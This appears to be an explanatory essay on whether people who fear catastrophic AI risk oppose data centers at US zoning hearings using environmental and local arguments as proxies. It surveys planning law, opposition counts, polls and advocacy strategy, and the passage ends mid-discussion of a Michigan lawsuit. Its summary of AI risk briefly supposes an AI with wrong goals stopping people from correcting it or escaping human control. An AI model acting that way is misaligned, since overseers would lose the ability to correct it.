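# The ethics of opposing data centers on environmental and zoning grounds when the real worry is AI risk

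## How did worries about AI risk reach planning hearings?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers. Data centers support online banking, shopping and communications, and the largest new ones train and run AI models. In the United States, developers usually need permission from a town or county to build one, so a planning hearing is one of the few occasions when an ordinary person can object to a piece of the AI industry before it exists. Some of the people who object are afraid that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The local board can seldom act on that fear, because the law mostly limits the board to considering what a building does to land and neighbors. These objectors therefore have a reason to talk about noise, water or electricity bills instead, and people on every side of these disputes disagree about whether doing so is honest and whether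 it is wise.

### Why the buildings matter to people who fear AI

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer trains one by having many thousands of specialized chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, for weeks or months, until its output improves. The most dependable way to get a better model has been to use more compute, the computing power that goes into training and running it. The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is far easier when they are close together, and every chip draws power and gives off heat. Developers therefore build very large campuses, which they measure in megawatts. A 300-megawatt campus running at full power would use roughly as much electricity as 250,000 average American homes, and that is no longer an extreme size. The campus being built in Port Washington, Wisconsin, for Oracle and OpenAI will need 1.3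 gigawatts, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026). Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals above 100 megawatts worldwide in the first half of 2026.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems that plan and reason better than people, that nobody knows how to make sure such a system pursues its makers' goals, and that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from correcting it. Another worry is that someone will use a capable model to design a pathogen. Many people who build AI share the fear. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on today's methods, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence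 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. But Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear is badly overblown, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now.

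People who take AI risk seriously and want to slow development have few physical things they can try to block. Research ideas and code are easy to copy, but a data center campus costs billions of dollars, takes years to build, is hard to hide, and can't open without land, power and usually a vote of approval. They reason that fewer data centers would mean less compute, and that less compute would slow progress at the frontier. This reasoning is incomplete, because many data centers have nothing to do with training frontier models, and objectors often can't find out whether the one they oppose does. In Festus, Missouri, where voters removed council members who had approved a $6 billion project, nobody had publicly identified the operator.

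### From filing to vote

A developer first lines up land and, ideally, a source of power, then files an application. If the zoning allows only farms or houses, the developer asks for a rezoning, which changes what anyone may build on that land. If the zoning already allows data centers under certain conditions, the developer asks for a permit for the one project, which is decided under the existing rules. County or town staff review the plans. A planning commission, usually appointed by elected officials, holds a public hearing where residents get a few minutes each to speak, and then it votes. On a rezoning, that vote is generally a recommendation, and the elected council or board of supervisors decides.

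Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a report from a firm that tracks opposition to data centers, describes a 300-megawatt project in Powhatan County, Virginia. Province Group wanted to build about 1.5 million square feet of data center there for $3 billion. In July 2024 the planning commission put off its decision while opponents complained of noise, traffic and damage to the environment. In October the county approved the campus by three votes to two. The opponents kept going, and could still target the substation and power lines that Dominion Energy, the utility, would have to build.

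The commission and the elected body don't always agree. Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved the zoning two months later. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission denied a permit and the council granted it on appeal after about five months.

Many applications never reach a vote. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, an Associated Press report (Levy, 2026), describes a project in Matthews, North Carolina, that would have funded half the city's budget. The developers pulled the project from the agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat. He said his messages from residents ran "999 to one against." Uptime Institute (2026) observed that cancellations after public protest typically come during land acquisition, zoning and planning. In the cases it described, no developer had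 yet invested in physical infrastructure.

A vote does not always settle the matter, either. In Warrenton, Virginia, every council member who backed an Amazon data center later lost their seat. Fortune (2026) reported in May that work on a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it. Developers had sued Saline Township over its zoning decision, according to *Harvard scholar* (Mural, 2026), an article by a Harvard researcher who follows these disputes.

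The objections at these hearings are fairly similar from place to place. People fear higher electricity bills, lost farmland and open space, the hum of servers, diesel generators starting up, and wells running dry. Air pollution comes up more as developers build gas plants on site to avoid waiting for the grid. Secrecy makes these fears worse. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents learned from released emails that officials had known about a proposed campus for a year, and one neighbor told Levy that the secrecy "drives people crazy." Some in the industry say opponents are spreading falsehoods about water and air.

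Teirstein and Yoder write in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that people come to even a single local fight for different reasons, and they name light pollution, greenhouse gas emissions and "existential fears about AI." They give no numbers for any of these, so the remark is evidence that some people attend because of fears about AI, but it doesn't show how many.

### How much have opponents stopped?

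The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consultancy 10a Labs. It tracks activists and local officials so that its clients can judge the political risk to large projects. Exponent (2025), another consultancy, noted that 10a Labs does research for AI and technology companies and used language models to help compile the first Data Center Watch report. A firm that sells advice about opposition has no obvious reason to understate it, but the first report names every project, so anyone can check them.

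That report counted 16 projects, worth $64 billion, as "blocked or delayed" from May 2024 to March 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* added 20 projects and $98 billion for the next quarter alone. The total for all of 2025 was at least 48 projects and $156 billion. The number of projects then jumped to at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter, Fortune (2026) reported in June. From April to June, the count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

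The monthly rate rose about sevenfold, from $64 billion in eleven months to $130 billion in three. Some of that rise may reflect a wider search, since the first report covered 28 states and the later one found opposition groups in 49.

"Blocked or delayed" is also a loose phrase, and headlines tend to omit "or delayed." Only $18 billion of the original $64 billion was blocked, which the firm defines as officials refusing a project or the developer withdrawing it in the face of opposition. One Arizona project accounted for $14 billion of that. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area that August, this time with the mayor's support. The firm treats a similar proposal on a nearby site as a new project, so it still counts the original as blocked.

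The other $46 billion was for "delayed" projects, meaning those that had fallen behind their original timetable while the developer kept seeking approval. These included the Powhatan campus, although the county had approved it, and the Santa Clara campus, which was five months late. More than half of the delayed money belonged to a single $24.7 billion plan in Prince William County, Virginia. In July 2026, after local protests and lawsuits, one of the developers, QTS, abandoned what appears to be the same project, near the Manassas battlefield, according to S&P Global.

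Data Center Watch itself warns that delays have other causes as well. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports that analysts at the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the AI data centers planned for the United States in 2026 to run late or fall through, mainly because of shortages of electrical equipment and power. A project that drew protests but had no transformers on order would probably have been late even without the protests.

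Counting only cancellations avoids part of this problem. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro, the market-research arm of a climate news outlet, found 25 projects canceled over local opposition in 2025, up from six the year before. According to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), that year's cancellations had reached at least $260 billion by early October, about half of it in the third quarter.

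The newest count, from a firm called Relae, is much lower. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 projects stopped by community pushback in that same third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments denied seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, which coincidentally matches the first Data Center Watch total.

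Two firms' dollar totals for the same three months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap News says that only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, so much has to be estimated, and the totals are not very reliable. There is better evidence that opponents are stopping or slowing more in 2026 than in 2025, since all three firms find this using different methods.

### Proxy arguments, and an invented hearing

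These counts don't show why anyone objected. Data Center Watch describes the opposition as largely about local concerns, but it bases that on the reasons opponents give in public and declines to assess their motives.

A local objection is sincere if the local effects it cites actually motivate the speaker. A proxy argument is one that a speaker gives in place of her real reason, because the real reason would not count or would not persuade. The argument may still be true, and she may believe it. A speaker has mixed motives if both the local effects and an unstated worry about AI motivate her to some degree.

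A rough way to tell these motives apart is to look for the speaker's true objection, the one whose removal would change her mind. If the developer redesigns the cooling system and eliminates the hum, someone who cared only about the hum will be satisfied, while someone who was using it as a proxy will raise another objection, such as traffic. Someone with mixed motives might do either, and may not know which until it happens. It is easier to apply this test to oneself than to a stranger at a hearing.

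The following hearing is invented. A developer has asked a rural county to rezone 400 acres of farmland for a 300-megawatt campus that will train AI models. Five people speak against the rezoning, and none of them mentions AI.

1. Walt lives a quarter of a mile from the site. He talks about noise, and noise is the only thing he cares about.
2. Denise lives on the same road. She expects the fans to keep her awake, and she is also frightened of what advanced AI may do to humanity. She talks about the fans.
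3. Owen works for a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. He has read the sound study, believes that Walt is right about the noise, and says so. He would not have made the trip for the noise.
4. Carla campaigns on AI risk too. She tells the board that the campus will use five million gallons of water a day. She knows that the figure is wrong, because the application in her bag describes a different cooling system and gives a far smaller one.
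5. Pete organized the yard signs and the bus, and he speaks about electricity bills on behalf of a residents' association. Nearly all the money comes from an out-of-state donor whose concern is AI risk. Pete has kept the donor's name off the leaflets, and he changes the subject when people ask who is paying.

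## Are local objections a stand-in for fear of AI, and who uses them that way?

At a real hearing, unlike the invented one, nobody can see that Owen and Walt came for different reasons. Before deciding whether people like Owen do anything wrong, it helps to know how common they are. That requires looking separately at why the general public opposes data centers and at what people who campaign on AI risk do. The answers could be very different, since almost every opponent in the country might be like Walt while a few campaigners behave like Carla.

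### What people tell pollsters

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 American adults in March and asked whether they would favor or oppose a data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." Seventy-one percent were opposed, give or take four points, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Gallup also asked the same people about a nuclear plant in their area, rotating the order of the two questions, and 53 percent were opposed. In Gallup polls since 2001, opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63 percent.

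The 71 percent is an imperfect measure of how people feel about a building. The question mentions AI, so anyone who dislikes AI had a reason to say no whatever they thought about noise or water. Gallup also asked it as part of an annual survey on the environment, after asking people how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers. To that earlier question, 46 percent had said "a great deal," and some of them probably still had it in mind when they answered the later one.

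Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* describes a separate web survey in April that let people explain their view in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, including traffic and better uses for the land. A similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

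Andy Masley, a writer who has spent more than a year rebutting claims about AI's environmental impact and who also worries about advanced AI, used Gallup's figures to work out how many data center opponents mentioned AI. Gallup put 14 percent of them under negative views of AI and 13 percent under specific concerns about it. It didn't publish the overlap, so the total could be anywhere from 14 to 27 percent, and roughly three quarters or more gave reasons unrelated to AI. The share who fear a catastrophe must be smaller, since a person can object to AI because it takes jobs or seems useless. Masley says very few of the written answers resemble the worries of people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm.

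The polls commissioned by Heatmap Pro are better evidence of how fast opinion has moved than of why. Its pollster, Embold Research, surveyed 2,045 registered voters in August 2026, and 75 percent said they would oppose a data center near where they live. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports a swing of 33 points in a year. Over the same year, strong support fell from 13 percent to 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), and even among Republicans opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points. An explanation of the backlash has to account for that speed and fit what people were saying before the swing. Change Research (2026) reviewed written answers from a March 2025 survey and found that energy demand was the most common concern.

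### Is the building the true objection?

Many commentators think data centers are being blamed for something else. Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) calls them a stand-in for larger anxieties over AI, jobs and economic inequality. The best argument for this view compares data centers with other things people don't want nearby. Americans are now less willing to accept a data center than a coal plant, even though pollution from a coal plant raises the death rate around it. Transmission lines are nearly as unpopular as coal plants, although they do almost no harm. These attitudes would be very odd if people were weighing physical harm. People who find this persuasive think the public dislikes AI, large technology companies, big money and new construction, and complains about water or noise because those objections are available.

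Even if this is right, the public isn't necessarily afraid of extinction. Some people who make the argument are very worried about AI catastrophe themselves, but they think such fear explains little of the backlash so far. They put more weight on concerns about jobs and distrust of the companies.

A survey experiment at the University of Virginia gives some support to the view that local objections stand in for fear of AI, and it doesn't rely on people to explain their own motives. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) used random assignment to compare reactions to data centers with reactions to distribution warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other three on the facility's pros and cons, but treat a proposed data center as a chance to judge the AI industry. This is probably the strongest single piece of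 evidence that the objections are about more than the building. But a data center differs from a landfill in many ways besides AI, and people may be judging the industry's profits, layoffs or conduct as easily as its safety.

Masley thinks people mostly mean what they say. He argues that for several years, the news outlets ordinary people trust told them that strange new buildings were using up water and driving up electricity bills. They believed it, and then a company proposed one nearby. He also thinks many of those stories were misleading, but people who are wrong about the water can still be sincerely angry about it.

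Masley tests the rival idea that people oppose data centers to get back at technology companies. In the polling he cites, only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7 percent of Microsoft and 8 percent of Amazon. Meta does worse, at 22 percent, but more people still like it than dislike it. Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular large buildings pollsters ask about, and anyone who wanted to hurt Amazon would presumably oppose those first. This is a good argument against the revenge theory, but it is weak evidence about fear of AI, because a person can like Amazon's deliveries and still be frightened of what its data centers are for. Masley also notes that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, and that a chip factory draws 11 points more opposition than an ordinary factory.

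The timing is stronger evidence for his view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that opposition to a local data center had risen 12 points since March, while expectations of AI had barely changed. If fear of AI were driving the opposition, one would expect the two to move together.

Opposition to data centers can grow even if opinions of AI stay the same. Someone may have disliked AI for years without having a way to act on it, then start opposing a local data center after hearing that people in the next county stopped one. So the Annenberg result weakens the claim that growing fear of AI explains the surge in opposition, but it doesn't rule out that people are acting on a dislike of AI they already had.

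The comparison with transmission lines is harder to use for those who cite it, because power lines have no special connection with AI. If people dislike power lines nearly as much as coal plants, the simplest explanation is that they dislike large construction projects in general. That suggests the stated harms aren't their only reason for objecting, but it gives no particular reason to think that AI is another.

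Other results are hard to reconcile with Masley's reading. In Gallup's March survey, 78 percent of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, as his account predicts. But so did 52 percent of people who weren't worried about it, and 65 percent of those who weren't worried about the supply and cost of energy. Some of these opponents may care about traffic or farmland, but that is a lot of opposition among people who don't share the main stated concerns.

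Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports an April Pew Research Center finding that having an existing or planned data center nearby has little effect on people's views. If noise and effects on wells were the grievance, neighbors should be angrier than people fifty miles away. Masley can fairly answer that most people learned about the harms from the news, but that doesn't explain why they believed it so readily. He suggests that AI may matter here, because people's opinions of it are too mixed for them to bother checking whether the stories are true. On that account, people oppose data centers because of the reported harms, but their dislike of AI makes them more likely to believe those reports.

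Written answers also can't fully show why people oppose data centers. Most people who are asked why they oppose a building near their home will talk about the building. They may leave out a reason that sounds strange, or not know what their reasons are. Masley accepts that people often don't understand their own beliefs, and he admits that his conclusion is convenient for someone known for correcting claims about data centers. He says he leans toward it but is uncertain.

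Some researchers think both sides put too much weight on AI and the environment. *What's in it for me?*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, concludes that opposition has more to do with anger at large corporations and government than with feelings about AI. Most of its participants were open to a data center if their community would get the benefits the company promised, but they didn't believe it would. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports polling in which the expected effect on community life mattered more than power bills. Such distrust would explain why technical assurances do so little, since people who assume the company is lying won't be reassured to hear that its cooling system recycles water.

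Many opponents probably have mixed motives. The Virginia researchers gave people five considerations: quality of life, the local economy, local resources, the environment and AI development. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said they took all five into account. Ticking another box takes almost no effort, so that figure probably exaggerates how much people think about AI. When opponents answered in their own words, the most common words were "water," "resources" and "environment." The institute's results therefore favor Masley when it asks people for their reasons, but favor those who disagree with him when it infers the reasons from an experiment.

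### What kind of survey would settle it

A pollster can apply the true-objection test to a whole sample at once, and the Rainey Center tried something like this. It told voters that many modern data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. Afterward, 37 percent of voters were more supportive and 6 percent were less supportive, which the center reported as a net shift of 31 points.

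Masley at first took this to mean that support had jumped by 31 points, which would have been strong evidence that water was many people's true objection. He withdrew the point after a reader explained that a voter who goes from furious to annoyed counts as "more supportive" but would still vote no. People who have just heard a reassuring statement can also guess which answer the pollster wants.

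A better survey would describe the same data center to everyone but randomly vary its purpose and its effects on neighbors. Some people would read that it trains AI models, and others that it stores hospital records. Half of each group would read that it makes ordinary amounts of noise and uses ordinary amounts of water and power. The other half would read that an independent engineer had confirmed that neighbors won't hear it, that it needs no new water, and that it can't raise their bills.

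As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 percent of people oppose the AI campus with ordinary impacts. If opposition falls to 35 percent once the engineer has signed off, but only to 65 percent when the tenant is a hospital, then most opponents' local objections were sincere. If those two figures are reversed, AI was the main concern. The Virginia experiment can't separate these explanations as well, because a warehouse differs from a data center in both its impacts and its purpose.

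The survey would need two further variations. The first would move the same campus to another state, which should end the objections of people who care only about noise but not of those who fear what the models might do. The second would separate fear of catastrophe from other reasons for disliking AI. Some respondents could read that no model trained at the site may be released until outside experts have tested it for catastrophic dangers, and others that the company will compensate local workers whose jobs its models replace. If the promise of testing changed few minds, fear of catastrophe would be a poor explanation of the opposition. Respondents would have to find the assurances believable, or the survey would again measure only distrust.

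On the evidence so far, dislike of AI probably matters more than the 14 to 27 percent who wrote it down would suggest, but nobody knows how much more. Either way, fear of an AI catastrophe looks like a small part of the public opposition. Most people who complain to a board about wells are almost certainly not secretly worried about extinction.

### Why a campaigner would be tempted

Campaigners on AI risk are a different group, and they have a clear incentive to talk about other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to build a public movement. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence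 that the ideas apply to AI.

In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

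The random selection makes the comparison between messages fairly trustworthy. But people were choosing the best and worst of four, so the result is only a ranking. It doesn't show whether the top message would get anybody to sign a petition or the bottom one would put anybody off. The abstract's claim that existential risk is the worst theme "across all demographics" is also slightly overstated, since the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

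None of the six themes was environmental, so the test gives no direct reason to talk about water at a planning hearing. If another trial included environmental harm, and it ranked first for willingness to act while extinction ranked last, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart the two arguments were. It would show that an argument caused the willingness only if the researchers assigned arguments at random and compared the results with people who saw none. It's also much easier to tell a researcher that you would act than to attend a county meeting. Still, the ranking would give a campaigner a second reason to talk about water, in addition to the fact that a planning board can consider water but usually not extinction.

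### What the people worried about AI propose and do

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their results that campaigners should mobilize people around harms they already recognize, then steer the resulting pressure toward rules that would also help prevent a catastrophe. In their example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, each of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality and wildlife eventually became a single environmental agenda. They also warn that the strategy might not work, because politicians could stop at something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

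The harms in this proposal come from AI, and the proposed rules are meant to reduce them, so it would be a stretch to call it a plan for proxy arguments about data centers. Someone who joined because she was worried about her son's chatbot would get what she asked for if the campaign succeeded. But like Owen, the organizers don't lead with their biggest worry.

Some effective altruists have looked at planning law more directly. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many people concerned about AI. One of them asked what could be learned about slowing AI down from NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), people who oppose development near their homes. One suggestion was to recruit influential older residents as advocates. Another person thought the idea was silly because AI companies could pay more or build elsewhere.

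In 2026, an AI-risk advocate made a more developed proposal for allying with data center opponents rather than lecturing them about the benefits of data centers. The advocate didn't think a moratorium was good policy, but would tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the opposition to AI and gave people worried about catastrophe a stake in it. One idea was to ask a relative on a county commission to add a clause to a local data center ban, forbidding AI companies to supply untested models to that county. The relative would presumably object that this was a matter for the state, but the aim was to get people thinking about what an untested model is, and a legal fight would help. The advocate also suggested trying this with state ballot measures, on the theory that even a losing measure puts its text in front of many voters.

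The clause is a strange example of hiding one's reasons, because it would state the worry about AI in the text of the law, where any resident could read that someone involved cared about untested models. Including it is more candid than Owen's testimony, although an ally who wanted only to protect her well might not be pleased to find it there. The advocate's support for the moratorium itself is closer to a proxy, since it rests on building a political bloc and not on the moratorium's merits.

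These proposals come from individuals and researchers, and it is harder to find organizations carrying out anything like them. PauseAI, a federation of mostly volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, asks for a binding international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Its leaders want to keep the message on catastrophic risk and don't want the public to see them as part of a general anti-AI movement. They have noticed that parts of the industry try to portray local data center opponents as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they worry that PauseAI could lose credibility if people see it as a group of rebels.

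PauseAI does use everyday worries to reach people. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job," uses anxiety about employment to start a conversation about extinction. PauseAI also organized a march in London in February 2026 with groups that focus on AI's current harms. This is fairly close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, but people can already see from the campaign's name that the organizers are worried about more than jobs.

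PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI, with its own leaders and approach, so PauseAI's policies don't determine what PauseAI US does when a county considers a rezoning. ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two other groups that warn of extinction, brief politicians and develop proposals for governing frontier models. The Future of Life Institute is known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. These groups advocate openly about AI models, which makes it seem less likely that they are secretly campaigning through local issues such as well water. But an organization's public demands don't show what each of its supporters says at a local hearing.

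Masley gives the most direct testimony on whether AI-risk groups behave like Carla. To his knowledge, no AI safety group is spreading false claims about data centers and water, and most of the ones he knows will patiently explain what is wrong with the claims if someone asks. He says nobody in effective altruism has suggested that he lie about water use or scolded him for correcting false claims about it, even though doing so might help companies build.

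Masley's statement carries some weight because he knows the field, and if its leaders had agreed to exploit the water story, they would have had an obvious reason to ask the story's most persistent critic to be quiet. But a real Carla would be especially unlikely to tell him her plans. He also has a reason to hope that nobody uses bad statistics, since he thinks doing so would damage AI safety, and he acknowledges that effective altruist circles can be insular. One insider's experience is decent evidence against an open, widely shared policy of lying, but weak evidence about what individuals do on their own. His statement also covers only false claims. It could still be true if there were many people like Owen, who says nothing untrue about the noise, or like Pete, provided that his figures on electricity bills were accurate.

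## Why can a planning board seldom refuse a data center because AI may be dangerous?

Owen would have less reason to talk about noise if he could tell the board his real worry and expect it to act. The claim that AI risk doesn't count in planning law is mostly true when a board rules on a permit, but much weaker when elected officials decide whether to rezone.

### Where a town gets its power over land

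American states have broad power to protect health, safety and the general welfare, and towns and counties get their share of it mostly from state laws that let them zone land. The Supreme Court approved zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), after a company complained that a village's new zoning had wiped out much of its land's value. The Court said it would strike down a zoning rule only if the rule was clearly arbitrary and had no substantial relation to public health, safety, morals or welfare.

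Taken literally, the words "health and safety" would cover the risk that AI kills everyone in the county. But states grant zoning power for a narrower purpose, to decide what people may build and do on each piece of land and how much they may burden their neighbors. A county with no authority over software doesn't gain it by calling a rule zoning.

When a planning board decides on a permit, it acts a little like a judge, hearing evidence about one application and applying the criteria listed in the county's code. It can refuse only on the basis of a listed criterion and substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough. If the application meets the criteria, the board generally has to approve it, and Michigan's zoning statute makes this explicit. Most states, however, treat a rezoning as a legislative act, so elected members can weigh almost anything that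 bears on the community's welfare. Courts will usually uphold their decision if reasonable people could disagree about it.

The planning commission in Fayetteville, Georgia, considered a rezoning request and a data center plan on the same night in January 2026, according to The Citizen's *Fayetteville Planning Commission Denies Data Center* (2026). An investment group had asked the city to annex and rezone more than 240 acres, partly to a "Business Park" category that allows data centers. The group wasn't proposing a data center, but the commission rejected that category and backed one that excludes data centers, without having to find fault with a particular building. The commission also denied a concept plan for a data center on land already zoned Business Park. A resident who attended put the crowd at about 100 and said every speaker opposed the plan. But because the zoning already allowed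 a data center, the denial was only advisory, and the developer had ten days to appeal to the city council.

### What happens if Denise mentions AI

Suppose Denise leaves out the fans. She tells the board that a model trained on the campus might one day escape human control or help someone make a pathogen, and she gives them the 2023 statement on extinction, which many prominent people signed.

If the county's zoning already allows data centers on that land, the developer has a use by right. Usually the only remaining step is a site plan review, in which officials check things like setbacks, drainage, screening and road access against the code. Denise's statement isn't relevant to any of these checks. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) describes a typical result. In October 2026, after nearly an hour of comments for and against, planning commissioners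 in Van Buren Township voted five to one to approve the final site plan for a one-gigawatt Google data center. Several of them praised Google's willingness to limit the noise.

Boards do sometimes refuse at this stage. Allen Park, another community near Detroit, denied a site plan for a 26-megawatt data center in June 2026 after postponing the vote three times, as Cunningham (2026) reported in *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*. But if a board can't identify a part of the code that the plan fails to meet, the developer has a good case on appeal.

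Denise's chances are slightly better if the code allows data centers only with a special-use permit, also called a conditional-use permit. The criteria often include a broad one, such as that the project must not endanger public health, safety or welfare, and she can argue that a data center fails it because AI could cause human extinction. The developer's lawyer will reply that this criterion covers a building's effects on its surroundings, such as traffic, fire or fumes. A court would probably agree, because otherwise a board could use the same criterion to reject a car-parts factory over climate change.

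Denise would also have trouble with the evidence, which has to concern this project. She would need to show that the campus will train frontier models and that this makes a catastrophe more likely, and she may not be able to find out who will use the building. It wouldn't matter much that Yann LeCun disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton about AI risk, because substantial evidence isn't an especially high standard and a board can believe one expert over another.

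About 110 people came to a planning commission meeting in Iron County, Utah, on a proposed 650-acre AI campus, according to FOX 13 News' *Iron County residents voice concerns over planned AI data center with officials*. Commissioners said that to reject the proposal entirely, they would have to prove that the developer would vastly overuse resources. They could attach conditions, such as a limit on water, before sending it to the county commission. They were discussing resources rather than AI, but a board that has to prove overuse has no obvious way to consider an objection to what the computers are for. The developer's representative also said the campus had no operator yet, so no resident could have shown which models it would train.

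Commissioners are also supposed to keep an open mind until they hear the evidence, which limits what Denise can achieve by lobbying them beforehand. In Indiana, Porter County's *Special Meeting Announcement* (2025) cites the need for plan commissioners to "remain impartial" as a reason for not taking comments on a data center that wasn't yet on the agenda. The county planned a separate public meeting about the project instead.

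Opponents who lose a permit decision often still win conditions. In July 2026, more than 100 people signed up to speak against a data center in Colorado Springs, and only 13 signed up to support it. Colorado Politics' *Colorado Springs Planning Commission rejects resident appeals to stop proposed data center* (2026) reports that the commission let the project go ahead by six votes to two. It required the company to get approval before exceeding 50 megawatts and to monitor sound on a second scale that gives more weight to low-frequency hum. Walt would probably be glad of a condition like that. The equivalent for Denise would be a requirement that outside experts test every model before its release, but a court would likely strike that down as an attempt to regulate the tenant's business through a land permit.

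The invented campus is on farmland, so it needs a rezoning, which gives Denise a real chance of stopping it. The elected board is deciding whether to change the county's rules, not whether the developer has met them, and developers have no general right to a change. Members can vote no because they would rather keep the farms. A member who agrees with Denise could say so publicly, and the refusal might well survive a court challenge if the board also found that the campus conflicted with the county's plan for its farmland.

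Whether AI risk alone could justify the refusal is much less clear. The developer would argue that the state gave counties the power to plan land use, not to slow a technology, and that blocking one campus would do almost nothing to protect the county's residents. The county would answer that the danger of AI is highly debatable, and that courts don't usually require a law to solve a whole problem. Both arguments are reasonable. Denise's chances would also depend on the state, because Oregon and Florida treat the rezoning of a single property much more like a permit application, decided on criteria and evidence.

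Officials have the most freedom when they are writing general rules rather than deciding on an application. Fresno, California, has considered a zoning change that would ban data centers citywide for ten years, and permanently after that unless the council acted (Dillard, 2026, *Fresno data center ban heads to Planning Commission*). The agenda item asks the planning commission to recommend the ban and to find it exempt from California's environmental review law (CivicFM, 2026, *Votes on recommending that the City Council prohibit data centers in Fresno*). The city would not have to prove that any particular data center would use too much water.

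Residents can talk about AI without straying from the subject when a board is drafting rules. In July 2026, people in Lexington, Kentucky, listed the industry's ties to AI among their concerns about new data center rules, along with energy use and pollution. WEKU's *Lexington residents pack public hearing on data centers. What are their concerns?* (2026) reports that the planning commission then tightened its draft, though that doesn't show which complaint persuaded it. When Baltimore County's planning board was drafting rules, organizer Joshua Long told it that he wasn't against AI as a whole but objected to the "forced inevitability of AI," according to WMAR's *'We should have a say'*. His remark was relevant because the board wasn't limited to a list of permit criteria.

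### What happened in Saline Township

Wide discretion may be of little use to a township that can't afford to defend it. In Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people, work on a $16 billion data center went ahead despite a local vote against it. The developer, Related Digital, needed the township board to rezone 575 acres, and on September 10, 2025, the board refused by four votes to one. The treasurer and residents gave the sort of reasons a planning lawyer would recommend. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said the data center conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire and emergency services weren't prepared for it, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Residents had objected to noise, the effect on wells and possible electricity shortages, according to The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial*.

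Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later. The Sun Times News lists three claims, the first being exclusionary zoning. In Michigan, a community generally can't shut out a legitimate land use entirely if the area has a demonstrated need for it. The township's code had an industrial category, but the township had put no land in it, and its master plan set none aside. The plaintiffs also claimed that the refusal didn't follow the township's own ordinance standards and was arbitrary enough to violate their right to due process. David Landry, a lawyer for the township, told an overflow crowd that a judge would go by facts and evidence. He thought the relevant "need" could be the whole county's.

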